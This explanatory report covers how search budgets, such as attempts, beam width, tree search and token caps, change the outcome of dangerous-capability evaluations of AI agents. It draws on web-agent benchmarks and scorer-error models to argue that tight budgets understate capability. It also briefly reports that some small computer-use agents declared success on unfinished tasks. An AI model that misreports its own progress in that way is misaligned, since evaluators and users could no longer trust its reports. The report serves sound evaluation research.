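# Search budgets at inference time in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI agents

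## What a search budget is and why an evaluation has to choose one

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI system can perform a task that would enable serious harm, such as an attack on a computer network. Developers and governments use the results when they decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to put around it. The system under test is usually an agent: a language model with access to tools, which acts, reads the outcome and acts again, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. The task itself sets no point at which such an agent should give up, so the evaluator has to set one, and the choice can change the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, offers an illustration. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, might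 succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. (A token is the unit in which language models read and write text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one.)

The model is the same in both cases, and only its search budget differs. A search budget is the total search the evaluator allows on a task: how many alternatives the agent may try at each step, how many steps it may take, how many fresh attempts it gets, and how many tokens or dollars it may spend. The 5% and 30% figures are hypothetical, but AISI had seen similar gains in its own cyber tests. Evaluators cap turns, tokens, time or spending to keep tests affordable and comparable. These caps mattered little when most models stalled early, because a larger budget then mostly added expense.

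### Why a score that is too low does more harm here

If a tight limit makes a coding model run out of tokens on an ordinary benchmark, the model scores lower than it deserves, but so do its competitors, and a customer choosing between them may lose little. People read a low dangerous-capability score as evidence that the model lacks the capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe how developers build safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) on the premise that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot do harm with it. Although a success in testing proves that the model has the capability, a failure proves only that it failed with these tools and this much effort, and someone who misuses the model later can make more effort.

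Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a benchmark of software vulnerabilities on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the cases in one category. Another team then built better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Only the increase from 71% to 100% comes from a larger search budget. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. That may be too strong for misuse by people, where an evaluator only has to outdo the likely attackers. Barnett and Thiergart grant this, but doubt that current evaluations manage it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar but milder claim, that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

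Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full capability, through prompts, tools, search or further training. Developers accept in principle that they should do some of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which commits the company to techniques that will "avoid underestimating model capabilities", but gives it half marks because it does not connect those techniques to the effort a real attacker would make.

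How strongly failed runs count as evidence against a capability depends on the search budget. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that a measured rate of harmful behaviour depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method, so the rate can change even when the model does not. Suppose a model has the capability and succeeds in 5% of runs at a small budget. Ten independent runs will then all fail about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). If a larger budget raises the success rate to 30%, all ten will fail only about 3% of the time. Ten failures at the small budget are therefore almost no evidence that the capability is missing, while ten at the larger budget are fairly good evidence. To do this calculation for a real test, evaluators need the success rate of a positive control, the paper's term for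 a reference model that they already know has the capability.

### The parts of an agent that searches

The policy is whatever chooses the agent's next action in a given situation. It can be learned, as in a trained model, or hand-coded as a program of rules. The scaffold is the program around a model that feeds it observations, runs its actions and manages its memory. A trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations in one run of the agent, from the start of a task to its end.

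An agent that considers more than one option needs a way to choose among them. A scorer ranks partial or finished solutions, usually with errors. A common choice is a language model prompted to rate them. A verifier reliably checks whether a solution is correct, but only once the solution is finished. For a programming task, the verifier can be a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. For a security exercise, it can be a program that compares the string the agent submits with a secret string hidden in the target system.

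The literature uses these words loosely. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, follow an older usage in which a "verifier" is a model trained to rate candidate answers. Such a model can be wrong, so it is a scorer. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) criticizes some earlier work for conflating scoring with verification. The paper divides a search system into four parts: a mechanism that proposes next steps, one that estimates how promising a partial solution is, a test of whether the goal has been reached, and a strategy for deciding where to look next. Evaluators can change the strategy without changing the model, which makes controlled experiments on search possible.

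### Four procedures on one small tree

For example, a task might last three steps, with two possible actions at each step, left (L) and right (R). Only one of the eight complete paths, RLL, succeeds. The policy goes left with probability 0.7 at every step. A scorer rates every unfinished path from 0 to 1.

| Unfinished path | Score |
|---|---|
| L | 0.6 |
| R | 0.5 |
| LL | 0.4 |
| LR | 0.2 |
| RL | 0.7 |
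| RR | 0.1 |

A single pass follows the policy to the end and stops. If the policy always takes the more likely action, the trajectory is LLL and the agent fails every time. If the policy samples its actions according to their probabilities, it produces RLL with probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15%.

Repeated sampling runs several attempts, each from the beginning, and a verifier picks out a success if there is one. The probability that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.853⁴, or about 47%, and with ten attempts it is about 80%. The method needs no scorer, but it is wasteful because no attempt builds on another, and seven in ten start with the same wrong step.

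Beam search advances one step at a time and keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, called the beam width. With a width of 2, the agent first proposes L and R and keeps both. It then extends each in both directions, giving LL, LR, RL and RR, and keeps RL and LL, which the scorer rates highest. Extending those gives four complete paths, including RLL, which the verifier accepts. The search took 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 proposals. With a width of 1 it would have failed, because the scorer rates L slightly above R, so the agent would drop R at the first step, and beam search never returns to a dropped path. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), which made this kind of search popular for language models, used a beam width of at most five on puzzles and writing tasks at most three steps deep.

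Best-first search keeps a list of every path it has not yet extended and always extends the one with the highest score, wherever it lies in the tree. Here it begins with L (0.6) and finds LL (0.4) and LR (0.2). Both score below R (0.5), so the agent backtracks, meaning that it returns to an earlier state to try a different action. In this case it returns to the start and goes right. Extending R uncovers RL (0.7), and extending RL uncovers the solution, after 8 proposals in all. Scoring L slightly above R would have made a beam search of width 1 miss the solution, but here it led to only two wasted proposals. *Tree of Thoughts* also has a depth-first version, which follows one path until it finishes or its score falls below a threshold before backtracking.

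*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) applies best-first search to agents that operate websites. Its settings are a reasonable list of what an evaluator has to choose: the depth of the tree, the number of branches at each state, the overall search budget, and the score at which the agent stops searching.

An agent can easily go back when the state is a piece of text, because it can drop the last paragraph. But an agent that has deleted a file or sent a message cannot undo the action just by deciding to, so the evaluator must provide a resettable environment, one that can be restored to an earlier state or copied. Without one, fewer search procedures are possible. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested agents on app and terminal tasks with lasting effects and allowed no resets. In their parallel version, the model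 drafts two or four plans, chooses one, and executes only that plan. Their rules excluded full beam search, which requires several live copies of the environment. An intruder on someone else's system would often be unable to use it either.

### What the search costs

A tree search needs many more proposals than a single pass once the tree is more than a few steps deep. For example, a beam search of width 4 with 5 proposals per state over 20 steps starts from one state, so it makes 5 proposals at the first step. At each of the other 19 steps, it makes 5 proposals for each of four states, or 20 in all. The total is 5 + 19 × 20 = 385 proposals, against 20 for a single pass. An evaluator could use the same 385 proposals to run nineteen complete single passes, with five left over, so a claim that beam search "works" ought to mean that it beats those nineteen passes. If the scorer is a language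 model that reads each proposal separately, the search needs another 385 model calls.

Davidson and colleagues made similar counts for published systems. Language Agent Tree Search, a 2023 program that had a model explore several lines of action on programming problems, created 5 options at each of up to 8 levels. It called the model twice per option, once to produce it and once to reflect on it, which took 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 times as much compute as asking the model once. For Tree of Thoughts on an arithmetic puzzle, they calculated more than 100 times as much, based on about 70 visited states with four model calls each.

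Proposals are a convenient unit on paper, but they differ in length and price. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, complain that published gains mix up the size of the policy, the cost of scoring and the cost of checking, and they ask researchers to report these separately, along with elapsed time. Their approximation for the computation on one task is

C_total ≈ 2 · P_policy · T_policy + 2 · P_eval · T_eval + C_verify,

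where P is the number of parameters of a model, T the number of tokens it processes, "eval" stands for the scorer, and C_verify is the cost of running the verifier.

The size of a token budget depends on which tokens are counted. An agent normally rereads its whole history at each new step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent writes 20,000 tokens over 20 steps and rereads 190,000 (0 at the first step, 1,000 at the second, up to 19,000 at the last). An evaluator who counts only output would record 20,000 tokens, and one who counts everything would record 210,000. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count input, output and reasoning tokens, whereas Yang and colleagues count reasoning and answer tokens. A budget of "2 million tokens" can therefore differ about tenfold between two laboratories, and the gap widens as trajectories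 get longer.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

For repeated sampling the standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The obvious way to measure it is to make k attempts and see, but a single batch gives a very noisy answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, instead make a larger number of runs n on each task, count the successes c, and compute

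pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The denominator counts every possible batch of k runs, and the numerator counts the batches that consist entirely of failures. Their ratio is the chance that a batch drawn at random contains no success. The evaluator then averages the result over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 12 runs, and we want to estimate pass@4, the probability that at least one of 4 attempts succeeds. There are C(12, 4) = 495 ways to choose 4 of the 12 runs, and C(9, 4) = 126 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 126/495, or about 0.75. Chen and colleagues show that it is biased to use the observed success rate of 25% and compute 1 − 0.75⁴, which gives 0.68. This formula allows the same failed run to be drawn more than once, so on average it underestimates pass@4, which is the worse direction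 for an error in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. This measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is correct, so it reflects success in practice only if somebody can recognise a correct sample. With a later version of the model, choosing among a hundred samples by running the unit tests solved 77.5% of problems, while choosing the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability solved 44.5%. Yang and colleagues express the final success rate as the probability that some candidate is correct, times the probability of submitting a correct one given that there is one. Pass@k measures only the first factor. That is reasonable for many harmful tasks, since an intruder can tell whether a login worked, but less so for a chemical recipe that nobody can check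 without a laboratory.

With a fixed token budget, more attempts mean shorter ones. An evaluator with 50 million tokens can use them all on one long trajectory (serial search) or divide them among several independent ones (parallel search). For the model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens, 50 million tokens are enough for 25 runs. If its chance is 5% on every task, the probability that at least one of the 25 runs succeeds is 72%, compared with 30% for the single long run. If the model instead solves one task in twenty every time and never solves the other nineteen, its average is also 5%, but 25 runs don't raise it. Readers of a report that gives only the average, without results for each task, therefore can't tell how dangerous repeated attempts would be.

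### Search that the scaffold does not see

In all the procedures above, the scaffold runs the search by prompting for proposals, storing them and selecting which to pursue. Current reasoning models also search on their own. Before acting, such a model writes a long working text in which it may try an approach, reach a contradiction, and start again from an earlier point. The scaffold treats all of this as one step with one action at the end.

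A cap on steps leaves much of the search unlimited, since an agent with 20 steps can still deliberate at great length before each one. A token budget limits both the steps and the deliberation, because abandoned lines of thought also use tokens. Some evaluators set two token limits. McFadyen and colleagues allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens for a whole trajectory in their main experiments, and separately limited the reasoning in each model call to 16,000 tokens. An agent could reach the per-call limit at a hard decision while most of its trajectory budget was still unused.

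It is therefore awkward to describe a model as tested "without search". The baseline in the comparison by Yang and colleagues is a single attempt, but that attempt may use up to 131,072 tokens on a mathematics or programming problem and 393,216 on an agent task. On programming problems, the model may also run its code on sample inputs before it submits. Experiments that add beam search or repeated attempts to a reasoning model measure what the scaffold's search adds to whatever search the model already does. The same additions had more room to help older models, which answered more or less directly.

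### Where the idea came from

Programs that play board games have long combined a learned sense of good moves with search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provided the first careful measurement of how one substitutes for the other. Jones studied Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. He trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network guided by tree search learns from games against itself, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. A selection of the snapshots then played on a nine-by-nine board with search trees of between 1 and 512 nodes. For every tenfold increase in training compute, players needed about fifteen times less compute during play to remain equally strong, until the tree was down to a single node. A weaker model can therefore match a stronger one if it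 does enough additional search.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised by the rate at which one could replace the other. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Even in Hex, search can replace training only up to a point. Each snapshot's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its tree grew, so after a certain size more search added almost nothing. Hex is also well suited to search because the rules are exact, simulated moves can be freely undone, and the winner is always clear.

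Davidson and colleagues carried the comparison over to language models. They reviewed ways of improving a model after its initial training, from web browsing to tree search, and expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. The gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the improved model and C′ is the estimated training compute a plain model would need to match its performance. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some above 20. Repetition alone was very effective in one case. A smaller version of AlphaCode, a programming system, beat a larger version trained with about a hundred times more compute when the smaller one could generate a million candidate programs per problem and the larger one a thousand.

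Davidson and colleagues estimated these figures from other people's published results rather than from their own experiments. They claim little confidence in any single figure and warn that inventors of a technique may have picked benchmarks on which it does well. Their safety conclusion does not depend on the exact values. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, so a wide range of people can add them after release, including techniques that nobody had thought of when the model was tested. They therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one that developers consider hazardous. The width of this buffer depends on how much more an agent can do with a larger search budget, which varies considerably by type of task.

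## Web agents given tree search with backtracking

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, by Koh and three colleagues, was an early test of how much more a fixed model can do on websites when its scaffold searches. The paper added best-first search around existing models and tested them on two benchmarks. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of popular kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that also require the agent to understand images. A typical instruction is to find the cheapest red Toyota below $2,000, and success is checked automatically.

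GPT-4o with search solved 26.4% of VisualWebArena, then a record, but *WebChallenger* (2026) lists an agent running on an open nine-billion-parameter model at 33.9%. On a newer benchmark, *WebArena-Pro* (2026), the strongest agents solve 62.3% of the tasks within 50 steps. The older experiment is still useful because it tested each model with and without search and then varied the search settings separately.

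### How the search works

The search starts from the agent's current page. In each round, it takes the first page from the best-first queue, scores it, and generates possible next actions from that page.

The scaffold samples the model's next action 20 times, with enough randomness that the samples differ, and keeps the five most common as candidates. The branching factor, b, is the number of actions it keeps. An action that the model almost never generates stays out of the tree however large the search budget is.

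The scorer, called the "value function" in the paper, is a separate prompt to a model that can read images. The prompt contains the task, recent screenshots, the actions so far and the page's address. The model judges whether the agent has succeeded (scored as 1), has failed (0), or has not succeeded yet but is on the right track (0.5). A single verdict is unreliable, so the scaffold averages 20.

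The scaffold can score a page only after the agent visits it, and visits are slow, so new pages join the queue with the score of the page they came from. The five pages that follow from one page therefore start out tied, and the agent has to visit them to find out which is best. Each visit counts toward the search budget, c, the maximum number of pages visited in one search. The depth, d, is the maximum number of actions from the starting page to any page in the tree.

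A search ends when a page scores above a threshold or when the budget c runs out. Either way, the agent goes to the best page it has found and, if the task is unfinished, starts a new search from there. The main experiments used b = 5, d = 5 and c = 20, and stopped each task after five committed actions. Because c applies to each search, an agent that commits to one action at a time could visit up to 100 pages per task.

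One shopping task asks the agent to add two types of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, GPT-4o adds the first item, returns to the homepage at its third step and never finds the second. With search, its first action also adds the first item, and it then backtracks from continuations that fail. The successful path goes from that first action to the sixth, which types a query into the shop's search box, and then to the ninth, which adds the right second item.

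On a WebArena task in a content management system, the search budget ran out before any page looked like a clear success. The agent had tried four first actions. One path ran through the third, fifth and sixth pages it reached to the tenth, which scored 0.68. (Seven verdicts of "success" and thirteen of "on the right track" would give that average.) The agent followed this path because it was the best it had found, and doing so solved the task.

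### What search added for each model

| Benchmark | Model | Scorer | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama-3-70B | LLaVA-34B | 7.6% | 13.5% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
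| WebArena | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o | 7.6% | 10.1% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |

Every run in the table stopped after five committed actions. More steps would not have made up for the lack of search, since GPT-4o scored only 19.8% on VisualWebArena with 30 steps and no search.

The weaker models gained the most proportionally, and Llama-3 more than doubled its score. But this overstates how much search helps Llama-3 on its own, because GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored the pages it reached. When LLaVA, an open model, did the scoring, the gain fell from 9.1 points to 5.9. Results in which one model both acts and scores are a cleaner test of how much search helps a model working alone. An evaluator testing an open model with search has to decide whether people misusing it would have a better model to do the scoring.

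Search helped less on WebArena. Koh and colleagues suggest this is because their scorer relies mainly on screenshots. On VisualWebArena, the gain was largest for tasks that take a person four to nine actions, where success rose from 12.7% to 22.2%. On tasks that take ten or more, it rose from 10.2% to 14.9%, but the agent was limited to five committed actions, too few to complete many of those tasks.

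### Where the gains slowed

Koh and colleagues varied the search settings on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, on which GPT-4o scored 24.5% without search. With depth and branching both set to 5, a budget of five pages per search raised success to 32.0%, and a budget of 20 raised it to 37.0%. The first five pages therefore added about 1.5 percentage points each, and the next fifteen added about a third of a point each. The largest budget they tried was 20, so the experiment doesn't show where the plateau begins.

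They then held the budget at 20 pages per search and changed the shape of the tree. The third column below gives the number of pages in a complete tree of that shape, including the starting page.

| Depth | Branching factor | Pages in a complete tree | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | – | 24.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 26.0% |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 32.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 13 | 31.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 31 | 35.0% |
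| 3 | 5 | 156 | 35.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 3,906 | 37.0% |

Looking one step ahead at five actions instead of three gave the largest gain per extra page, adding 6 points for two more pages. Going from depth 2 to depth 5 added only 2 points, or four tasks out of 200, which could easily be chance. This is weak evidence against deep search, because a depth-2 tree with five branches already has more pages than the budget of 20 visits covers. Greater depth could only change which pages those 20 visits went to, and it might have helped more with a larger budget.

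The same agent could instead make several complete attempts and let the scorer pick one. Success then levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Tree search with a budget of five pages did slightly better, reaching 32.0% with roughly the same compute as five attempts. Both methods depended on a scorer that makes mistakes. Tree search reached 43.5% when the benchmark's own success check replaced the scorer, and repeated attempts would probably also have done better with a verifier.

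Tree search helps partly because the agent sees where an action leads before committing to it. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent without that ability. The agent sampled several candidate actions at each step and executed the most common one without trying the others. On 165 WebArena tasks, success rose from 38.8% with one sample to 43.2% with ten, then stayed at 43.0% with twenty, while token use rose from 96,000 per task to 1.8 million. On a benchmark of live websites with longer tasks, twenty samples lowered success from 22.6% to 15.1%. That result comes from a single run graded by a language model, but success fell steadily as the number of samples grew. Lee and colleagues think the votes split between actions that differed in wording but not in effect. Having a model choose among the candidates worked better than voting on average,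 but the model sometimes overruled a correct choice that nearly all the samples agreed on. Their final method, which calls that model only when the samples disagree, beat voting and used fewer tokens.

### The price of going back

Pressing a browser's back button can lose the text typed into a form or the position on the page, so Koh and colleagues backtrack by resetting the whole website and repeating the actions that lead to the page they want. Reaching a page four actions into the task takes one reset and four actions, even if the agent was one click away from it a moment earlier. Repeating actions takes time but requires no new model calls, so it doesn't count toward a token budget. An agent using this search can need up to 20 times as many model calls as one that never looks ahead.

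Replay also requires a website that someone can reset. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that VisualWebArena's sites run in Docker containers, sealed software packages that restart from the same saved state. Live websites can't be reset this way, so an agent that has placed an order on one cannot easily take it back. Koh and colleagues suggest a classifier that keeps such actions out of the search, but some tasks require placing an order.

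*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) presents a tree search that allows irreversible actions but postpones them. The agent can undo scrolling or opening a menu because these change only what the browser shows, whereas submitting a form or deleting an item changes data on the server. The scaffold flags most buttons and the Enter key as risky before the agent uses them. Afterwards, it inspects the browser's requests to see whether any would change stored data. Only about 37% of the flagged actions were irreversible. After an irreversible action, the scaffold discards all earlier pages and starts a new tree from the current one. To backtrack in other cases, it tests the way back in a second browser tab, compares each page with a saved copy, and abandons the attempt if they differ.

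Their component tests on 155 WebArena tasks showed less benefit from backtracking than Koh's results. GPT-4o scored 54.8% when it considered several actions at each step but never went back. Adding a plain tree search lowered this to 51.6%, a difference of five tasks. Special treatment of irreversible actions and faster returns to earlier pages left the total unchanged. A better rule for choosing the next action, which favours safe actions early on, raised the score to 58.7%, and checking the way back in a second tab brought the complete system to 60.0%. Still, about 40% of the tasks that the complete system solved on the whole of WebArena involved at least one return to an earlier page, though fewer than 3% needed five or more.

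Dihan and colleagues also varied the budget on all 812 WebArena tasks. The success rate was 24.4% with 5 steps, 42.7% with 10, 48.4% with 15 and 54.6% with 20. This curve is much steeper than Koh's, mainly because the budget covers the whole task, so an agent with five steps cannot finish a task that needs eight even if it makes no mistakes. Koh's budget of 20 was a larger allowance because it applied to each search.

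An agent can avoid backtracking by predicting what each action would do. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) describes an agent that uses a language model to simulate the result of each candidate action before executing one. The agent performed about as well as tree search on VisualWebArena, was four to five times more efficient, and also worked on live sites. Its lookahead is only as accurate as the simulation, whereas an agent that visits a page sees its actual contents.

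### Budgets that agents leave unused

In all these tree searches, the scaffold decides when to stop. Most other agents decide for themselves, so they may not use all of a larger budget. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, measured this with agents that could call a search engine and a tool for reading web pages. Their main test was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3% correctly when it could call each tool 10 times, 10.5% with 30 calls and 12.6% with 100. Limits above 100 brought no further improvement. Even when allowed 100 calls to each tool, it made only about 14 searches per question and opened one or two pages, then stopped because it judged its answer good enough or gave up.

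Liu and colleagues then added a few lines after each tool call showing the remaining budget. With 10 calls per tool, this agent scored 12.8%, about the same as the original agent with 100. With 100 calls it scored 14.6%, and it continued to improve at larger budgets. A more elaborate scaffold, which planned, checked its answers and made new attempts until the calls ran out, reached 24.6%, or 18.7% counting only the first answer that passed the scaffold's own check. The plateau at 12.6% therefore came from the original scaffold. An evaluator who raised the limit from 100 to 1,000 and saw no change would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model. Recording how many calls the agent made could have revealed the error.

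Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, put the remaining budget into the search rule. Their method picks the next node of the tree at random, with a probability proportional to

V^(1/r),

where V is the node's score and r is the fraction of the budget still left, in tool calls or tokens, whichever is scarcer. Suppose two nodes score 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget left, r is 1 and the better node is twice as likely to be picked. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4 and the better node is 2⁴ = 16 times as likely. The search starts broad and ends up following its best lead.

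They tested this on questions that require facts from several documents, which the agent retrieved from a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Using the open model gpt-oss-20b, their search matched the reference answer exactly on 33.8% of questions with 5 tool calls. Independent attempts followed by a majority vote reached 33.4% with 20 calls. At a budget of 10 calls, they also took the method apart:

| Method | Exact matches |
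|---|---|
| Independent attempts with a majority vote | 26.8% |
| Tree search, next node chosen at random | 21.5% |
| Tree search guided by scores | 30.9% |
| Tree search guided by scores and remaining budget | 38.8% |

As in the tests by Dihan and colleagues, tree search without good guidance did worse than no tree search. The advantage of tree search at 5 calls may be partly an artefact of the budget, which also allowed only 2,000 output tokens. Many independent attempts may have run out of budget before giving an answer, whereas the tree search forces an answer when the budget is nearly gone. Retrieval also changes nothing in the environment, so the agent could return to any branch without extra steps, which it could not do on most websites.

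Lee and Choi (2026), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, studied models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on a user's own hardware. Their agents operated a desktop computer from screenshots on 361 tasks. Raising the step limit from 15 to 100 barely changed the success rate for most of the models. Fewer runs hit the limit, but more ended with the agent declaring success on an unfinished task. Showing the agent its earlier screenshots helped more. Average success rose from about 18% with only the current screen to above 25% with one earlier screenshot and 28.6% with four, then fell to 27.2% with eight. In a second design, one model wrote plans and another carried them out. Four candidate plans worked better than one, but this design still succeeded less often than the single agent and used far more tokens.

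These results seem to conflict with Koh's finding that weak models gained most from search, but the setups differed. In Koh's tests, GPT-4o scored pages for Llama-3, and a scaffold returned it to an earlier page when a path went badly. The small models that Lee and Choi tested got more steps but had to catch their own mistakes. Their flat curves are therefore weak evidence of what the same models could do with tree search and a strong scorer, both of which anyone who downloads an open model can add.

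## Beam search with a scorer that makes mistakes

A wider beam is less likely to drop the right path, but it does not always help an agent succeed. In experiments on fixed models, success sometimes rises with width, sometimes stays flat and sometimes falls, even for the same model on the same questions. These differences are often due to the scorer.

### Why a wider beam helps

Qu, Qin and colleagues, in *Calibrate Once, Choose the Beam*, offer a rule for choosing the width before running a search. In their setup, one language model both proposes steps and judges them. Its precision, p, is the proportion of the partial solutions it approves that really are closer to the goal. The beam width is k, and L is the average number of steps in a task. All k partial solutions in the beam are bad with probability (1 − p)^k. The search survives a step if at least one is good, and it has to survive every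 step, so

success ≈ [1 − (1 − p)^k]^L.

With a precision of 0.7 and ten steps, the rule gives these figures:

| Beam width | Surviving one step | Surviving ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 3% |
| 2 | 91% | 39% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 76% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 92% |

A scorer that is wrong three times in ten is almost useless when the agent keeps one path, but quite good when it keeps four. Longer tasks need only slightly wider beams. For a 90% chance that a good path is still in the beam at the end, an agent needs a width of 4 for ten steps and 6 for a hundred. Something must then pick that path out of the beam, and the formula doesn't cover this step.

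Qu and colleagues tested the rule on 100 small mazes. They measured a precision of 0.816, for which the rule gives a width of 3. The search solved 98 mazes, while ten independent samples with a majority vote solved 9 and took slightly longer. This comparison somewhat favors the search, because a program can check a path through a maze instantly. A fairer comparison would have counted a maze as solved if any of the ten samples was correct.

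Measuring the scorer's precision takes little labelling. Qu and colleagues used 160 labelled moves from 24 mazes, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points either way if the labels are independent. Over ten steps, that range of precision gives a success rate of 6% to 27% at width 1, but 86% to 98% at width 3.

The rule multiplies probabilities, so it assumes that mistakes are independent, both between the paths in a beam and from one step to the next. Suppose precision is still 0.7 overall, but at one step in twenty every path the scorer keeps is bad. A width of 4 then gives 57% over ten steps instead of 92%, and no width can give more than 60% (0.95 to the tenth power). An evaluator who widened the beam would see results level off near 60% and might mistake that for the model's limit.

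Mistakes that are correlated from step to step lower the success rate less. If the same blind spots all fall in one task in twenty, the agent fails that task and solves nearly all the others, so with a width of 4 it solves about 91% of tasks. Qu and colleagues point out that their rule is conservative when mistakes are positively correlated between steps. Their point does not cover mistakes shared by several paths at the same step, which are likely when one model judges similar paths.

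### Why the best score is often a lucky one

Under the survival rule, an extra place in the beam can never do harm, so success can level off but never fall. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, explain how a wider beam could make things worse. They treat each candidate's score as its true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. One candidate is right, and the other n − 1 are all equally wrong, with a true quality lower by Δ. The right candidate gets one draw of noise, while the wrong ones get n − 1 draws between them. The luckiest of those draws is on average about

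σ · √(2 ln(n − 1)).

Once this exceeds Δ, the best wrong candidate scores higher on average than the right one. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the largest useful number of candidates:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

In their experiments, each of the k paths in the beam gets k continuations, so each step has k² candidates and the maximum useful width is the square root of n̂, rounded down. If the quality gap is twice the noise, the limit is 8 candidates, or a width of 2. If the gap is three times the noise, the limit is 91 candidates, or a width of 9. A modest improvement in the scorer can therefore allow a much wider beam. The approximation is cautious for small pools because it overestimates the luckiest draw. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives 2.3σ, whereas the true average is about 1.7σ.

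A larger search can find better candidates even as the scorer overestimates the winner by more. Suppose true quality and the scorer's independent errors are both normally distributed around 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. With 4 candidates, the top score averages 2.3 and the winner's true quality averages 0.46. With 16 candidates, those averages rise to 3.9 and 0.79.

In the model used by Dalal and colleagues, quality falls as the pool grows because exactly one candidate is right and every added one is wrong. The right candidate becomes harder to pick out, although taking the top score is still better than picking at random. They call this the hardest case for beam search and treat their limit as a lower bound on the safe width. In a real search, the added candidates come from the same policy, and some of them are usually right.

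A more realistic reason for a decline is that the scorer rates certain wrong answers above right ones. Suppose 60% of an agent's candidates are right and score 0.7, 38% are wrong and score 0.3, and the remaining 2% are wrong but score 0.95. The search picks a right candidate if the n candidates include at least one right one and none of the wrong ones that score 0.95, which has probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.38ⁿ. The second row below shows the same calculation for a harder problem, on which only 5% of the candidates are right and 93% are wrong and score 0.3.

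| Share of right candidates | 1 candidate | 4 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 5% | 5% | 17% | 43% | 13% |

On the easier problem, a small search improves results a great deal, but a large one seriously hurts them. On the harder problem, even the largest search does better than a single sample because correct candidates are so rare. The average curve for a benchmark that mixes the two would not match the curve for either problem.

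### The same models with different scorers

Dalal and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. They compared two scorers. The first was perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a model finds a text. Each model scored its own reasoning, with lower perplexity counting as better. The second was a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct.

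| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen | Process reward model | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama | Process reward model | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | Process reward model | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

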